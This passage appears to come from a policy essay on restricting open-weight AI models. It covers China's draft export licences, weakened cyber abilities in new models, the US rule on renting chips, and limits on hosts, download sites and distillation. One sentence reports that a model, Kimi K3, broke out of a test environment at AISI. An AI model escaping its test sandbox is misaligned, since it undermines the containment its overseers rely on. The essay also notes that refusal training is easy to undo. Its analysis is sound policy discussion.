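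Registration has apparently not blocked such releases. According to etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026), an account run by China's state broadcaster reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing. The account was defending the policy, and etnet's summary does not name the models.

The draft may even speed up some releases temporarily. The controls exempt weights that are already public, which ChinaTalk points out gives companies a reason to publish models above the thresholds before the rule becomes final.

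The comment period ended on 15 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), published on 3 December, still described the additions as a proposal, although the firm may have written it earlier. The registration requirement was the only part of the announcement known to be in force.

### Reduced abilities and a closed Qwen

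In November Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg that Chinese developers were releasing advanced models with weaker offensive cyber abilities and better defensive ones. Tencent had reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it that month, and Moonshot had done something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba presented the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights, so users could not download or modify the full version.

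Ding and Anderson give no test scores for the new models and do not explain how Tencent and Moonshot reduced the abilities. The method matters for any model with public weights, because undoing refusal training is usually easier than supplying material on cyberattacks that the developer left out of the training data. Xiaojian Li, the founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that removing such material is a good compromise between cost and effectiveness but cannot eliminate the risk. A model may also learn from ordinary programming how to attack software, as GLM-5.3 seems to have done.

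Weaker new models do not reduce the danger from older ones. An attacker who finds Hy4 unhelpful can still download GLM-5.3. If Hy4 is worse than GLM-5.3 at every stage of an attack, it adds little or nothing to that attacker's abilities, and the gap between open models and the best closed models stays wider than if Hy4 had been stronger. A closed Qwen has a similar effect, except that Alibaba can monitor its customers.

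The proposed export rules may have contributed to the weaker cyber abilities. The releases came only weeks after the announcement, which left little time to retrain a large model, but the companies could have known about the rules earlier. According to etnet, officials began preparing the revision in the first half of the year and consulted leading companies before publishing it. The prohibition on malicious-code technology also gives a developer with foreign users a reason to keep its models well away from that category.

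However, the companies had other reasons to be careful. CrowdStrike had just reported Vapor Panda's attacks with a DeepSeek model. Ding and Anderson also mention that Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment at AISI, though it did not try to breach other companies' websites. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said publicly that models' cyber abilities would become strong enough to make real harm possible. Z.AI had delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 over such concerns two months before the draft appeared. Export rules would be the likelier explanation if Tencent or Moonshot kept the stronger abilities in versions for customers inside China, but if the companies removed them everywhere, general concern about misuse would explain it at least as well.

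Commercial motives are a better explanation for Alibaba's decision. The draft promised automatic licences for open releases, so Alibaba had little reason to expect a refusal. Webster says open weights bring Chinese developers publicity, investment, talent and perhaps a way to earn revenue later. Qwen was already among the most downloaded model families in the world, so Alibaba had less to gain from more publicity. If the flagship is closed, customers have to pay Alibaba because they cannot use another host. The company also planned models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times, and would need income to train them. This evidence doesn't prove a commercial motive, and Alibaba may have had several motives.

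### Chips and remote computing

A government can also slow several rivals at once by limiting the computing power they need. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies can rent the same chips in other countries. The US House Select Committee on the CCP found that China was bypassing the controls through cloud services and also lawfully buying large volumes of advanced chips.

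On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls for the US Commerce Department, issued an interim final rule on renting access to chips. As The Vanguard USA (2026) summarises it, a supplier needs a licence to export covered chips to any data centre in the world that will give certain foreign companies access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP". TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. The limit applies to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or one of 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

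Twelve million units is the maximum computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. If each chip can perform a quadrillion (10¹⁵) calculations a second and the developer achieves 40 percent of that speed, 750 chips would need about two years to match the 2 × 10²⁵ calculations used in the largest Chinese training runs. A training run of 10²⁶ calculations would take more than ten years. The same chips could run 11 copies of Kimi K3 at once with the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for each, so the threshold hardly limits the use of a leading model, even though it seriously hinders training one.

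To apply the rule, data centres and chip exporters must find out who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. The limit covers a single data centre or several linked ones, so a company can't avoid it by dividing a training run between connected sites. A company could still use separate rentals below the limit to run many copies of a finished model. Suppliers also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. American companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt from this licence requirement.

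Data centres that already serve the affected companies must get a licence within 90 days of the rule's effective date or face future export restrictions. The rule does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops. It takes effect when the Federal Register publishes it, with 60 days for comments.

The rule also formally rescinds the January 2025 controls that BIS placed on the weights of closed models but never enforced. The November rule instead limits the chips that a rival would need to train a comparable model.

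Chip limits could lengthen the lag between closed and open-weight models by slowing Chinese developers, who publish many of the strongest open weights. But a chip shortage can also encourage open release. Webster notes that Chinese companies with few chips struggle to serve their users while training the next model. Publishing the weights lets companies elsewhere serve the model.

### Hosts, download sites and distillation

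Khawam's argument for controls at chokepoints is strongest for models too large for most people to run. A commercial host that offers Kimi K3 can check a customer's identity, watch for signs of an attack and close the account. A government could require these measures of every host, including those that rent out bare servers, or host companies could agree on common rules. An attacker would then have to find a host outside the arrangement, use a stolen identity or buy hardware. The November rule does not require these measures, because it is based on who owns a customer rather than what the customer does with the model. Rules for hosts would also not affect anyone running a small model on a private computer.

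Download sites could also act together. If Hugging Face removed a model and other sites blocked files with the same hash, casual users would have fewer places to find it. The block would still miss altered files and copies people already have. Coordination would be more useful against new versions with their refusals removed, provided the sites also agreed to check what an uploaded model does.

Limits on distillation protect an ability only while no open-weight model has it. Once one does, anyone who can run that model can collect unlimited answers in private. To limit distillation, a provider can cap the number of answers each customer receives, look for accounts that collect answers in bulk, and ban resale to unknown users. Providers would also have to share information about suspicious accounts, because a rival that one provider blocks can turn to another.

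| Control | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese export licences | Chinese developers | Developers elsewhere, users inside China, holders of published weights |
| Chips and remote computing | Companies from listed countries that need many chips | Anyone who runs a finished model on a few chips |
| Rules for cloud hosts | Attackers who rent computing power | Attackers with their own hardware or a small model |
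| Rules for download sites | People who have not yet found a copy | People who have a copy or receive one directly |
| Limits on distillation | Developers who copy closed models | Developers who train independently or copy open-weight models |

Chinese licences are the most direct of these controls on new open-weight models, and a company could not easily avoid them by moving abroad. ChinaTalk gives the example of Manus, a Chinese startup that moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, but the deal was reversed after a Chinese security review. Under the proposed rules, a similar sale would need an export licence.

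### The case for and against joint restriction

The best argument for joint limits is that they remove each developer's excuse for not acting. A company that delays releasing its weights on its own loses users and may not prevent any harm, as in the example of the two developers. If a rule also delays comparable models, the delay has an effect and rivals gain no advantage. Anthropic has written some of its safety commitments to apply only when other developers do the same. A licensing system could assure each developer that the others will act too.

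Restrictions work only if they cover nearly every supplier. If either China or an American company delayed a powerful model while the other published an equally capable one, attackers would use the published model. The planned US testing programme exempts open-weight models from both countries. An agreement would be easier to reach among frontier developers, because few companies can afford to train a competitive model, than among the thousands of people who modify weights after release.

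The opposing argument is that a rule strong enough to limit many suppliers gives great power to whoever grants the exceptions. The Chinese Commerce Ministry promised extra support for technology exports between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. Access to advanced models could then depend partly on a country's relations with Beijing. American officials had similar power in June, when they approved which organisations could use Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

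Export controls also leave the restricted ability with the state that imposes them. Charles Li, chief analyst at the security research firm TeamT5, told Bloomberg that Beijing increasingly sees the cyber abilities of its models as strategic assets. The Chinese draft would stop companies from exporting malicious-code technology but not from developing or supplying it within China. State-linked hackers could therefore keep the best tools while foreign companies lost a model that might have helped them find their own weaknesses. The rule would do more to hinder criminals abroad, provided they did not already have an equivalent tool.

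Defenders could lose help even where the rules are meant to spare them. The draft prohibits technology for creating malicious code but only requires a licence for technology that finds vulnerabilities, a distinction that reflects the usefulness of finding vulnerabilities for defence. In practice the two overlap, since a defender often has to build a working attack to confirm that a flaw is serious. GLM-5.2, for example, might have been less useful in Hugging Face's investigation of its July break-in if the model's offensive abilities had been weaker. Ding and Anderson report better defensive abilities, which suggests that Chinese developers are trying to avoid this loss, but nobody has shown how well they have succeeded.

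Countries and organisations without leading models of their own have the most to lose. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, expects a cutoff to hurt the startups and research institutions that depend on Chinese models even more than it hurts the Chinese industry. Webster points out that American companies keep even their older models closed, so few comparable replacements would exist. These users could keep running the weights they have, but their models would fall further behind each year. They could also buy access through a Chinese API, which the draft leaves unrestricted, but they would have to send their data to a foreign company that could end the service at any time.

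Supporters of the Chinese rules answer that automatic licences will keep open models available and that the controls cover only a small part of AI technology. This is a fair description of the draft, but these features also limit what it can achieve. If nearly every open release gets immediate approval, neither users abroad nor attackers lose much. Refusing approval more often would increase both the possible safety benefit and the harm to users who depend on the models.

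A shared limit would also need some understanding between China and the United States. The Chinese Commerce Ministry said in its October statement that it favoured talks with other countries, based on mutual respect and equality, about the spread of AI technology and the risk of losing control of it. The statement contained no proposal for a common threshold for publishing weights or for checking whether the other side was observing one.
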